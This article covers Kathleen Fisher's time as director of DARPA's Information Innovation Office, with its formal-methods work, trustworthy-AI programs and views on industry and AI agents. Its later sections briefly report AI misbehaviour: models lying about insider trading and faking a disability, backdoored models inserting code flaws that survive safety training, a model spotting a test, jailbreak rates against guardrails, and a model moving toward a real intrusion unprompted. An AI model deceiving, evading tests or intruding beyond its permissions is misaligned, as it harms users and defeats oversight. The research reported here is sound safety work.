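# Kathleen Fisher as director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office

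## Fisher, DARPA and the office she took over, to 2022

Kathleen Fisher is a computer scientist who directed the Information Innovation Office (I2O) at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from May 2022 until autumn 2025. DARPA is the US military's agency for high-risk research, and I2O was its office for artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and information. DARPA renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026. Fisher's portfolio included most of the agency's AI research, according to The Gradient's *Kathleen Fisher* (2023), a podcast interview. She took the job six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

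Fisher studied at Stanford, where she wrote her doctoral thesis on type systems, the rules that let a programming language reject certain faulty programs before they run. She then worked at AT&T Labs Research, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD*. According to DARPA's official biography, she first worked at the agency from 2011 to 2014. She was a program manager in I2O and created two programs, one on secure software for military vehicles (HACMS) and one on probabilistic programming for machine learning (PPAML). From 2016 to 2021 she chaired the computer science department at Tufts University. She returned to I2O as deputy director in October 2021 and became director in May 2022.

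### How DARPA works, and what an office director decides

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that foreign technology would not surprise the country again. DARPA has no laboratories and pays universities, companies and other outside teams to do the research. Its own technical staff are program managers, who think up a program, choose the teams and check their progress. In 2016 DARPA reported having about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average.

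The managers are temporary too. A speaker at I2O's open day for would-be contractors said that everyone with the authority to make decisions has "an expiration date on their badge". The office replaces about a quarter of its people every year. DARPA's transcript doesn't name the speakers, but this one mentions separate interviews with "me" and with the office's deputy, so she was almost certainly Fisher.

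Anyone seeking DARPA funding has to answer eight questions that come from George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) lists all eight. The first three cover what the proposer is trying to do (stated without jargon), how it is done now and where that falls short, and what is new in the approach that might make it succeed. The others cover who would care, the risks, the cost, the duration, and the midterm and final "exams" that would show whether the program had worked.

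I2O uses the same questions to hire program managers. Candidates write a paragraph or two answering the first three, and the office returns the draft with criticism, partly to see how they respond to it. The speaker's example of a hopeless pitch was the transporter from Star Trek. It is easy to explain what it would do and how people travel today, but nobody has reason to think it could be built.

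An office director has a good deal of power over people and ideas, but less over money. She sets the office's strategy, decides which candidates to encourage and interview, and shapes their ideas. Candidates who pass the office's interviews must still meet the agency's director, and new programs need funding approval from the agency's Tech Council. The office director also cannot make the armed forces use the results. Military buyers plan their budgets about three years ahead, often before the technology exists, and a speaker at the same event thought it natural that only one or two programs ever make it through the whole process.

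Most of the ideas come from people below the director. Matt Turek, Fisher's deputy, called them "very bottom-up-driven" in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. I2O's programs are therefore better evidence of what Fisher encouraged and let through than of her own ideas. Programs also run three to five years, so almost everything under way in May 2022 had started under somebody else.

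### Formal methods and HACMS

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was Fisher's idea, and it established her reputation at the agency. The program was a bet on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software.

A test checks a program's results on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input. The engineer first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the software must do or must never do, and then proves that the code meets it, usually in a form that another program can check. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) rank the techniques by effort in *The HACMS program*. Type systems, the subject of Fisher's thesis, take the least effort. They run automatically on any amount of code but guarantee rather little. Interactive proof assistants take the most effort. A specialist with a doctorate can use one to show that a program of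 up to about 100,000 lines does exactly what its specification demands.

Researchers had promised bug-free software by this route for decades without delivering it. By 2011, however, automation had improved. Many questions about a program can be answered by checking whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a very long logical formula, and the tools that search for such combinations had become much faster. On identical hardware, the best tool from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best from 2011 took about 40 seconds.

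The other encouragement was seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls everything else) that an Australian group had proved correct. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it took eleven, with nine more spent on the proof tools. Verifying all the software in a helicopter this way would have taken too much work, so the HACMS teams verified the most important parts and isolated the rest.

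The program worked on vehicles in pairs, one open to all the researchers and one closed. The air vehicles were a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The ground vehicles were a small army robot and a heavy transporter truck, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4. The air team had $18 million over four and a half years.

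A team of professional attackers tested the vehicles' security. They had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks per attempt, but no physical access, because the program was about remote attacks. At the start they broke into every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

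The air team then replaced most of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about the new version:

- It is memory safe, which rules out the large family of attacks that work by reading or overwriting memory a program should not touch.
- It throws away any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

Six weeks of attacks on this version failed, so DARPA made the next round of tests harder. The quadcopter and the helicopter each had one computer to keep the vehicle flying and another to handle flight plans and communications. On the second computer, seL4 separated two compartments. One held the verified security-critical code, including the code that talked to the ground station, and the other held ordinary unverified Linux software, such as the quadcopter's camera application. The attackers got administrator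 rights inside the Linux compartment. They broke the camera software, once while the quadcopter was in the air, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. Fisher and her colleagues call this a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes, because most of the old software can stay.

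Some of this happened after Fisher had returned to academia. ARIA, the British research agency she later joined, dates the helicopter test to 2014, but the seL4 group recorded in its own log that the helicopter flew with the kernel in July 2015. John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, her co-authors on the 2017 paper, ran the program after her.

Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, a one-page summary, that the attackers failed to disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in every test after the first. The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but also lists remaining problems. One aircraft could violate its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers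 had modeled its braking badly. The vehicles' communications had weaknesses, which was expected because DARPA had put much of communications security out of scope early on. Engineers who were not experts in the proof tools sometimes believed they had guarantees they did not have.

Fisher's summary covers only the two aircraft, which explains why it differs from Draper's account on the ground vehicle but not why it differs on the geofence. Draper ran the attacks, so its account is safer to rely on, and Draper still calls the advances "revolutionary".

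Draper attributes the geofence and braking failures to the specification. Software can do exactly what its specification demands and still do the wrong thing. Fisher and her colleagues had warned of this in general terms: "the results only apply if the assumptions are satisfied". HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and its guarantee about valid messages does not help if somebody jams the radio. Their best example is CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. When the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs, he found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in the description of the hardware. In the part the proof covered, six processor-years of testing found no case where the compiler produced wrong code.

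In 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful program, judged ten years on. The program's techniques have been adopted much less widely than its reputation suggests. In her November 2024 strategy slides, Fisher wrote that "we know how to build software that is much harder to hack" and that the remaining job is to get the Defense Department to use the techniques.

### The office in 2022

I2O already divided its work into four areas before Fisher joined. MeriTalk, a trade news site, listed all four in its report on the office's October 2020 call for proposals, a year before she arrived as deputy. The table gives each area's purpose and an example from the programs the office was running or presenting in November 2024.

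| Area | Purpose | Example program |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient AI | Capable AI that the military can trust, including under attack | GARD: defenses against inputs crafted to fool machine-learning systems |
| Confidence in the information domain | Measuring, protecting and detecting attacks on the information people rely on | SemaFor: tools to detect falsified media and work out where it came from |
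| Resilient, adaptable and secure systems | Software, old and new, that is much harder to break into | V-SPELLS: verified improvements to the security and speed of large legacy software |
| Advantage in cyber operations | Tools for attack and defense in computer networks | INGOTS: automatic construction of chains of exploits, to learn how serious a system's flaws are |

GARD shows how AI adds to the old security problem. Turek explained in the CSIS interview that an AI system has all the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of its own. For example, the right sticker on a tank can make an image classifier mistake the tank for a school bus, even if the code has no bugs.

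The office was large by DARPA's standards. Lewin (2025) reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* that Fisher led more than 50 programs and about 20 program managers. Each number is around a fifth of DARPA's 2016 total. ARIA also gives a figure of $500 million for the portfolio, but does not say whether this is a yearly sum. If so, it is about an eighth of DARPA's $4.1 billion budget.

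Fisher inherited an AI campaign called AI Next. In September 2018 DARPA had promised more than $2 billion over several years for "new and existing programs", so not all of the money was new. DARPA's *AI Next* puts the number of programs at about 50. Their aims ranged from automating security-clearance checks to making AI more robust, able to explain its results, and less demanding of data and power. In the announcement, DARPA said that the machine learning of the day needed huge amounts of good training data, coped badly with changing conditions, could not explain its results and came with "limited performance guarantees", a problem that would have been familiar to Fisher from HACMS.

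DARPA's proposed solution was a "third wave" of AI that could adapt to context. I2O was still thinking along these lines when Fisher returned. *Broad Agency Announcement Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2021), DARPA's call for proposals from the month she became deputy, lists the emerging focus as combining symbolic models (explicit, human-readable rules and concepts) with statistical learning, and developing systems that learn how to learn. Its description of the AI area does not mention large language models.

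Accounts of DARPA and AI often say that roughly 70% of the agency's programs involve the technology. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, a page written after the summer of 2023, applies the figure to the whole agency, as did Turek in March 2024, and not to I2O alone, which was one of six technical offices. The figure includes any program that benefits from AI, such as one that uses machine learning to sort its data, and Turek's version also included autonomy. DARPA's page separately counts "more than 30 programs" that explore or advance AI itself. If DARPA was still running about 250 programs, 70% would be 175 of them, and fewer than one in five of those would have been researching AI itself. Most of Fisher's influence on AI was in that smaller group, and AI Forward, the initiative she began in 2023, was about making AI systems trustworthy.

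## Making AI trustworthy, 2022–2024

Fisher's office wanted AI that people could "trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so". The phrase comes from DARPA's *How to create AI technology we can trust* (2023), the press office's introduction to a podcast episode that excerpts one of her talks. Fisher had spoken on trustworthy AI in Pullman, Washington, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Turek still used nearly the same phrase in 2024.

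People trust unreliable machines, especially ones that sound confident, and ignore machines that are right. Meeting the standard therefore requires helping users judge when to trust a system, as well as improving the software.

Fisher's strategy slides, which DARPA published in November 2024, divide trust into three parts: the system operates competently, interacts appropriately with humans, and behaves ethically and morally. For example, an AI that helps army medics decide whom to treat first would have to assess injuries correctly, flag uncertain assessments to the medic, and follow medical ethics.

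DARPA expected that making AI trustworthy would require research in three areas, which it called foundational theory, AI engineering and human-AI teaming. With better theory, engineers would know what a kind of system can and cannot do before building one. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*, an interview from spring 2023, Turek said that no existing theory let developers build a model like GPT-4 and know in advance how it would perform, so they built the model and then tried to find out what it could do. A useful theory might show how to split an intelligent system's abilities into parts that still behave predictably when combined.

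Turek compared AI engineering to bridge-building. A bridge engineer who knows the load and the span can look up in a table which beams will hold. AI developers, in his account, work as if they were building a bridge, driving cars and trucks over it, and rebuilding it each time it fell until it stayed up. AI engineering would have to give them something closer to the bridge engineer's tables.

Human-AI teaming would require users to trust the AI the right amount. Turek said in the CSIS interview that DARPA's earlier program on explainable AI had found that people whose first few encounters with a system go well tend to over-trust it later, while people whose first encounters go badly tend to under-trust it. He wanted a planned series of early encounters that would leave users with an accurate idea of what the system can do.

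Ethics is one of the three parts of Fisher's definition, but DARPA did not give it its own research area. The agency mentioned it only as part of the general goal and expected theory to "inform guardrails".

### AI Forward

AI Forward was Fisher's attempt to find out what research to fund next. According to DefenseScoop, DARPA had the idea before ChatGPT's release. DARPA held two workshops in the summer of 2023, one online and one in Boston, and Fisher described them that October in the agency's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023).

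Applicants answered questions about their expertise and the ideas they thought most important. A panel of government AI experts then chose about 100 people for each workshop, the most that the company running the sessions thought it could manage. The panel looked for a varied group who could come up with new ideas. Many people asked to observe, but Fisher's office turned them all down because observers tend to make participants disengage.

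Participants began by sticking notes on a wall, with prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if". They grouped the notes, and small teams asked what each idea would take and what might make it impossible, with some people assigned to look for flaws. The teams kept developing the ideas people still wanted to work on. Fisher estimated that they went from "probably 800 or so crazy ideas", many overlapping, to 35. Participants wrote these up in three-page papers and ten-minute videos. A further "bridging workshop" brought the two groups together and produced about as many more, Fisher said in a podcast interview quoted by The Cipher Brief.

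Fisher named the three most popular technical themes:

- Human-AI alignment, including systems that are aware of a user's intentions and formal ways to describe intent.
- How to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity.
- How to detect and defend against the "weaponization of values".

Detecting and anticipating AI-enabled attacks was also popular. So the participants reintroduced ethics by including values in two of the top three themes. The ideas Fisher gave as examples were more practical. They included better ways to evaluate AI, systems that can reason about their own weaknesses, federations of smaller systems in place of one large one, and "friction" to keep a chatbot's confident tone from lulling people.

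Fisher called the format "wildly successful". She was judging the brainstorming, since DARPA had not yet announced any of the research that came out of it.

### Three small bets

That research consisted of three AI Explorations (AIEs), one more than planned. An AIE is meant to start within three months of its announcement and to show within 18 months whether an idea is feasible. The awards were small. In the third project, a team could get $600,000 for a nine-month feasibility study and another $400,000 for a nine-month proof of concept, according to HigherGov's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)* (2024), a copy of the contract notice.

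The first program was **FoundSci** (Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery). Its program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, wanted to do for scientists what automatic code generation had done for programmers, as he explained in Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered 'autonomous scientist' to help researchers* (2023). According to DARPA's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery*, the obstacle was that people had to build a field's background assumptions, such as the electrochemical properties required of a valid protein, into an AI system by hand. FoundSci's "autonomous scientist" would find such assumptions itself, propose hypotheses and experiments, and use its own uncertainty to decide what to learn next.

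DARPA's page marks FoundSci as complete and reports no results. Industry has since built something close to what FoundSci called for. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. It made four new contributions to the scientific literature and reproduced three findings from manuscripts it couldn't access while running. FoundSci also called for skepticism and scientific reasoning, and discoveries alone don't demonstrate either. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) argues that such systems still lack this reasoning.

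**FACT** (Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions) followed in November 2023. Companies have good commercial reasons to make chatbots easy to use, but DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* raises the concern that this ease leads people to accept answers uncritically. FACT paid for software that would track the user's and the AI's assumptions, estimate the consequences of a proposed action, and slow the conversation down when the stakes were high. The software might ask, "Have you explored other options?" or list its own assumptions for the user to check.

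FACT produced the best evidence of the three. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), which it funded, tested whether an AI assistant should change its behavior according to how much the user trusts it. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated, and its well-calibrated version was right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the doctors on their own.

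Both high and low trust in the AI distorted the doctors' judgment. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the assistant argue against its own answer when trust was high and offer supporting reasons when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The findings also held when the assistant was a real language model.

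The weak point is that the assistant has to know how much the user trusts it. Participants in the experiments reported their trust after every problem, which seems impractical in a command post. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the assistant, but could not do it accurately enough.

In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a group's conversation, describe where the members' beliefs conflict, and write a remark meant to make them look at the evidence again. Such remarks are rare in real conversations, with an average of 3.46 per group in one dataset of 500 groups solving a logic puzzle, so GPT-4o generated most of the training examples. The model learned to favor the better of two remarks both with and without seeing the description of the conflict.

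GPT-4o also judged the results. On the logic puzzle, it preferred the new model's remarks to a baseline model's 75.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for DPO, a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. On transcripts of real people working out the weights of blocks, the figures were 90.9% and 89.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Human annotators checked a sample of the GPT-4o-written pairs set aside for testing, but no group of people has worked with the model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write remarks that GPT-4o prefers, but not whether those remarks help people make better decisions. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that too much friction could also halt a collaboration.

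**EMHAT** (Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams) was the third AIE, after FoundSci and FACT. DARPA posted its notice in January 2024 and credits the AI Forward workshops with informing all three. Experiments on teams of people and AI systems are slow and expensive, so DARPA proposed replacing the people with "digital twins", language models that imitate a variety of human teammates. Researchers would measure how often the simulated teams completed a task and how the AI adapted to its teammates.

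Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, reported early work under the same name. They analyzed conversations of real teams from an older DARPA program to learn what a digital twin would have to imitate, and found that some kinds of empathetic message seemed to lower trust in the AI. Their simulations were preliminary. Among other cautions, they note that language models are poor at numerical reasoning, so it isn't clear what their trust ratings on a questionnaire mean. A digital twin is useful for studying trust only if it over-trusts in the same situations as people do, and checking this requires slow experiments with people.

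### Four larger programs

Most of the office's money for trustworthy AI went into full programs, which took four quite different routes to assurance.

**GARD** (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) began in 2019, before Fisher returned. Its researchers built defenses against known kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, such as the misleading sticker on a tank, and also developed new attacks. Turek called the defenses state of the art, but the figures Fisher gave in a March 2024 talk were for attacks. According to GovConWire's *DARPA's Kathleen Fisher On The Promise and Pitfalls of AI*, GARD researchers in 2023–2024 broke the safety guardrails of open-source language models almost every time, compared with 87% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 50% for GPT-4. GARD released its tools, some developed with Google researchers, as open source and passed some to the Pentagon's Chief Digital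 and AI Office to adapt for military use.

Turek designed **SemaFor** (Semantic Forensics), which started in 2020. An earlier program, MediFor, had produced algorithms that gave images and videos a numerical integrity score. SemaFor added two harder tasks, determining whether an item came from its claimed source and whether somebody had made it with malicious intent. Turek expected AI-generated media to become so common that merely detecting it would be of little use.

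Fisher's favorite example was a set of models of particular people. Everyone's face moves in its own way during speech. One side of a person's mouth might rise on the word "hello". With enough genuine video of someone, SemaFor's researchers could model these habits and check whether a new video matched. Fisher cited the fake video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender as the kind these models were meant to detect. Because the method needs a stock of genuine footage, it is much more useful for famous people than for private citizens.

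Fisher also said that SemaFor could detect manipulated radiology images "with high confidence", in GovConWire's paraphrase, and that the program had transitioned to the Department of Homeland Security. Neither she nor Turek gave an error rate. As the program wound down in 2024, it was releasing some of its algorithms as open source so that companies could build products on them.

**ANSR** (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) began with a call for proposals in 2022. It was the closest of the four to the "third wave" that DARPA had promised in AI Next. A neural network learns from data, but it stores what it learns in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. A symbolic system follows explicit rules that somebody has to write, but engineers can inspect it and sometimes prove things about it. A hybrid might learn from data and still have parts that engineers can prove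 things about. Turek added that hybrids might need less data and run on small devices with no internet connection. In spring 2023 he said he had not yet seen a successful hybrid.

**AIQ** (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), the last of the programs, began in 2024 and was the most direct attempt to measure trustworthiness. A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds on a chosen set of questions, but it is a poor guide to how the model will do on different ones, which are common on battlefields. AIQ sought a mathematical guarantee about what a model can do across a whole class of problems. Turek said AI developers lack this kind of theory, which bridge-builders have. Fisher's November 2024 slides give aims for ANSR and AIQ but no results, which is expected for AIQ because it had only recently begun.

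### How far trust became measurable

Fisher's strategy was to fund techniques "that would increase trust in quantifiable ways if successful". In FACT, which came closest to this goal, Srinivasan and Thomason measured over-trust and under-trust as percentages and then reduced both, with practicing doctors among their subjects. Researchers also made progress on the machines themselves in Assured Autonomy, another I2O program, where they applied formal methods to a machine-learning system that steers an aircraft away from other aircraft, and tested it in a real plane. Turek claimed the program could make "assured statements around certain classes of machine learning algorithms". Even GARD's attack rates were useful, since they quantified what had been a vague worry about guardrails.

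The case against is that these numbers don't show whether to trust a system with your life. An attack rate depends on the attackers, so it may fall because the model is safer or because the people attacking it have run out of ideas. A HACMS proof, by contrast, ruled out whole families of attack, including ones nobody had thought of. The guarantees from Assured Autonomy covered certain classes of algorithm, but Turek still complained that the guardrails on large language models "break down pretty easily". There is no agreed measure of ethical behavior. SemaFor's researchers struggled even to define malicious intent in a piece of media, which Turek thought was probably the program's hardest problem.

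The FACT result also depended on information the Pentagon would not have about a new model in a new situation. Srinivasan and Thomason had set the AI's accuracy themselves and knew the right diagnosis in every case, so they could say that a doctor trusted it too much. AIQ's job was to determine how accurate a model would be in a new situation.

On this evidence, Fisher's programs made more progress in measuring how people trust AI than in measuring whether the AI is trustworthy. She does not seem to have disagreed, as she concluded on a November 2024 slide that the "statistical nature of current models means they aren't trustworthy".

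## What she expected of AI companies and AI agents, 2023–2024

Companies built the models that Fisher called untrustworthy. The largest companies could outspend her office many times over, so she had to decide which problems to leave to industry. In October 2023 she told DARPA's press office that the agency should fund work that matters to national security and "would not happen without DARPA's investment". In *A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception*, a later interview on the website of the security vendor Darktrace, she described this as high-risk work that other agencies wouldn't take on.

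### Dividing the work with industry

Fisher presented the office's strategy in November 2024, on slides that also carry Turek's name. The slides contrast industry with the Defense Department. Companies have massive amounts of data and computing power, while the department has limited amounts. Companies seek profit and compete, while the department has a purpose and cooperates. Mistakes have low consequences for companies and high ones for the military.

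Fisher's argument depends most on how serious the consequences of a mistake are. One of the commercial failures on the slides is an Air Canada chatbot whose error ended in a refund. An airline can tolerate that kind of error, so it has little reason to pay for near-perfect reliability, but a commander cannot tolerate an AI that mistakes a school bus for a tank.

DARPA could not simply build its own models because it could not afford computing power on Facebook's scale. Fisher and Turek valued Facebook's 350,000 top-end Nvidia chips at $10 billion, almost two and a half times DARPA's whole budget of $4.1 billion, which also had to pay for research on aircraft, medicine and much else. Princeton had 300 of the same chips, worth $9 million.

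Fisher and Turek said they did not believe that industry alone would meet every national security need, or that "the scaling hypothesis is all you need". The scaling hypothesis is that AI will keep getting more capable, perhaps up to human level, if developers just make the models bigger and add data and computing power.

Fisher and Turek planned to build on the companies' models. DARPA would seek access to them and share new techniques with the companies in return. It would also experiment on open-source models, which researchers can download, inspect and retrain. Four companies were already supplying models to competitors in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Fisher and Turek added a warning not to "fixate on foundation models", because other kinds of AI matter too.

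At the office's 2023 open day, Fisher had explained how she applied the rule. DARPA's transcript doesn't name the speaker, but a later speaker credits the answer to "Kathleen". She said her office would not work on models that combine text with images and sound, or on getting new information into a language model, because companies were going to do both anyway. It might work on multi-level security, which lets one system handle material at several levels of classification without leaks between them. The military would probably want that sooner than industry. She admitted that the office could not perfectly predict what companies would do and when.

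She officially stayed out of AI policy, saying "DARPA doesn't do policy" in the December 2023 podcast quoted by The Cipher Brief. She thought the agency gave policymakers options, because they couldn't introduce a technology until someone found out whether it was possible.

Three months later, in the March 2024 talk reported by GovConWire, she did offer "my personal opinion" on policy. She said the country needed to "lean in" and find out what current AI was good for in national security. She argued that people who don't use the technology won't understand its threats, and that adversaries will get ahead while those people wait for somebody else to perfect it. She also called hallucination a really big problem for national security and said nobody had found a lasting way to control the models.

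These positions are compatible if the military starts with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as the routine reports and summaries she gave as examples. But the fear of falling behind is also a reason to use AI where mistakes could do serious harm, and "lean in" doesn't specify where to stop.

DARPA divided the work in much the same way after she left. Its *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a new university research program, describes military needs as underfunded because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". Eight leading AI companies took part in the January 2026 workshop that agreed on the program's research challenges, which include control and interpretability (working out why a model does what it does). Their agreement is better evidence than DARPA's own claim, because DARPA has to justify its budget.

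Companies do work on both subjects, however, so the contrast between profit and purpose is too simple. Anthropic has an interpretability team and has published investigations of its own models' misbehavior. But Fisher claimed only that industry would not meet all the military's needs, and that still seems right.

### Was scaling enough?

Fisher had doubts about scaling partly because it required so much data and money. According to the slides, companies had already trained on essentially all available text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was trying to raise $5–7 trillion, at least a fifth of US economic output in 2021. Fisher and Turek called these requirements "unsustainably high".

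They also doubted that larger models would reason. They cited a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. They wrote that language models were memorizing arithmetic instead of learning how to do it.

In 2023 Fisher thought that progress at the frontier was slowing a little, partly because of a shortage of chips, and that this gave DARPA "a little bit of breathing space". She said people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, was close were "a bit more optimistic than reality". She thought some problems would stay very hard at any scale. One of her examples was the halting problem, which is that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to all computers, but nobody has shown that people can escape it either, so it is a poor argument against AI that matches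 people.

By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Supporters of scaling can fairly say that Fisher's examples of what models could not do were outdated within two years. Companies made this progress mostly with large, general models and better training, rather than with the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules that her office had funded.

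On their slides, Fisher and Turek listed OpenAI's o1, then two months old, under "Progress, but less flashy", and described it as a way to observe a model's thinking. It was the first reasoning model. Companies train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, and that training was a major reason agents later became better at planning.

Her literal claim, that scale is not *all* you need, has held up better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that improvements in algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though some of them advanced the frontier.

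Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If labs need a lot of computing power to discover better algorithms, an agency with little of it will struggle to discover them first. AI Forge tries to deal with this by giving university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models.

### Seven forecasts

In 2023 the office listed seven things it expected industry to do. Fisher and Turek assessed those expectations themselves in November 2024. In one assessment, they mention retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

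| Forecast in 2023 | Office's verdict, November 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models need fewer resources to develop, train and use | Yes and no | Still mixed: algorithms are much better, but Kaplan stresses how much compute research needs |
| Fewer false, harmful and biased responses, but not none | Yes, but brittle | Still brittle: DARPA wants methods that go beyond "brittle system-level guardrails" |
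| Models combine more kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video | Yes | Yes, now routine |
| Models use outside databases and tools, such as theorem provers | Yes | Yes: agents search the internet and run code |
| Models learn continually, from added data or updated outside sources | No, new knowledge comes through RAG | Partly: models rely more on live outside sources, but DARPA warns that conflicting information makes them unpredictable |
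| Developers can change part of a model without retraining all of it | In progress | Unsettled: DARPA is seeking ways to steer models while they run, which is not the same as lasting edits |
| People can find out what a model "knows", how it knows it and where an answer came from | In progress | In progress: DARPA reports that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" |

The forecasts have no dates or numbers, so grading them is a matter of judgment. Fisher and Turek graded their forecast on continual learning strictly. It allowed for "updating the external resources", which is more or less what RAG does. But they had reason to be strict, because irrelevant documents led RAG systems into errors, and the systems sometimes answered when they shouldn't have.

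Continual learning also exposed a flaw in the rule for dividing the work. In 2023, Fisher left the task of adding new information to models to the companies because they would do it "as soon as they can". A year later, she reported in her slides that the only way to load a large body of new knowledge into a model was to retrain it from scratch. The rule did not reliably identify problems that were valuable to industry but too hard for it to solve soon.

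Otherwise the results fit her view of the companies fairly well. The companies delivered features that customers notice, such as images and tools, sooner than ways to trace an answer to its source, which an intelligence analyst needs. None of the seven forecasts included the biggest change of the next two years, agents that work alone for hours, though Fisher had separately predicted agents as a danger.

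### "Agents run amok"

In the December 2023 podcast, Fisher listed new threats that came with AI, including over-trust, bias and poisoned training data, and ended with "what I call agents run amok". Very soon, she said, there would be agents that were fluent and persuasive, could write and run code, and had an internet connection, "which means to a first approximation, connected to everything". They would be able to act in both the physical and digital worlds. She asked how anyone would keep them from causing something really bad.

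Fisher told GovCon Wire in early 2024 that things will go wrong with any new technology (*DARPA Wants to 'Build AI Systems We Can Trust'*). How badly they went wrong with AI would depend on how much power people gave the systems "or how much power they can get on their own".

By November 2024, she and Turek had titled one of their slides "No reliable way to control models". As evidence, they cited a series of published attacks, one of which cost 20 cents, and the finding that retraining a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training. They saw no reason to expect guardrails to work better on agents than on chatbots.

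They also expected agents to deceive their users. Models had already pretended to have a vision impairment and lied about insider trading. Researchers had also deliberately trained models to put security holes into code, and safety training did not remove the behavior. This shows that deception can persist once models have learned it, but not that they develop it on their own.

Fisher and Turek thought agents might be able to tell when somebody was testing them. In their example, an Anthropic model had to find a sentence about pizza toppings among documents about programming and careers. It found the sentence, and its output noted that the sentence looked out of place and that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or a test.

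The slide on agents also includes the line "Saving grace so far: planning is hard". An agent that can't carry out a plan does little damage, whatever its goal. Within a week of the release of AutoGPT, an early agent program, somebody had used it to create ChaosGPT, whose goal was to destroy humanity.

The office had no answer yet to the larger question of AGI. At the same event, a speaker said that it was short of program managers for AI and most wanted people who could think about AI's consequences for national security, including questions such as "how do we defend against AGI?" and "Is the existential risk of AGI a thing or not a thing?" Existential risk here means the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. DARPA's transcript doesn't name who gave each answer, but the context suggests that this speaker was Fisher, because the speaker described the office's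 hiring and also asked about "agents run amok", a phrase of Fisher's. She seems to have thought the risk serious enough to hire people to study it, but not to have made up her mind about it. On the slides, she and Turek suggested that learning to defend against the misuse of agents might also help with AGI.

### What happened to the saving grace

Planning was indeed hard for AI agents in 2024. Fisher and 17 others wrote *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a report on a workshop held that May at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report describes an agent that was asked to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch and reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

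An agent's errors compound over a task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 98% of the time. A fairly small improvement in each step could therefore take agents from nearly useless to very useful, and something like this happened between 2024 and 2026.

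Toner and colleagues also ranked hacking systems by how independently they act. They placed an AI that wins a "capture the flag" contest, a staged hacking exercise, below one that carries out a real intrusion. In July 2026 a model moved from a staged exercise toward a real intrusion by itself.

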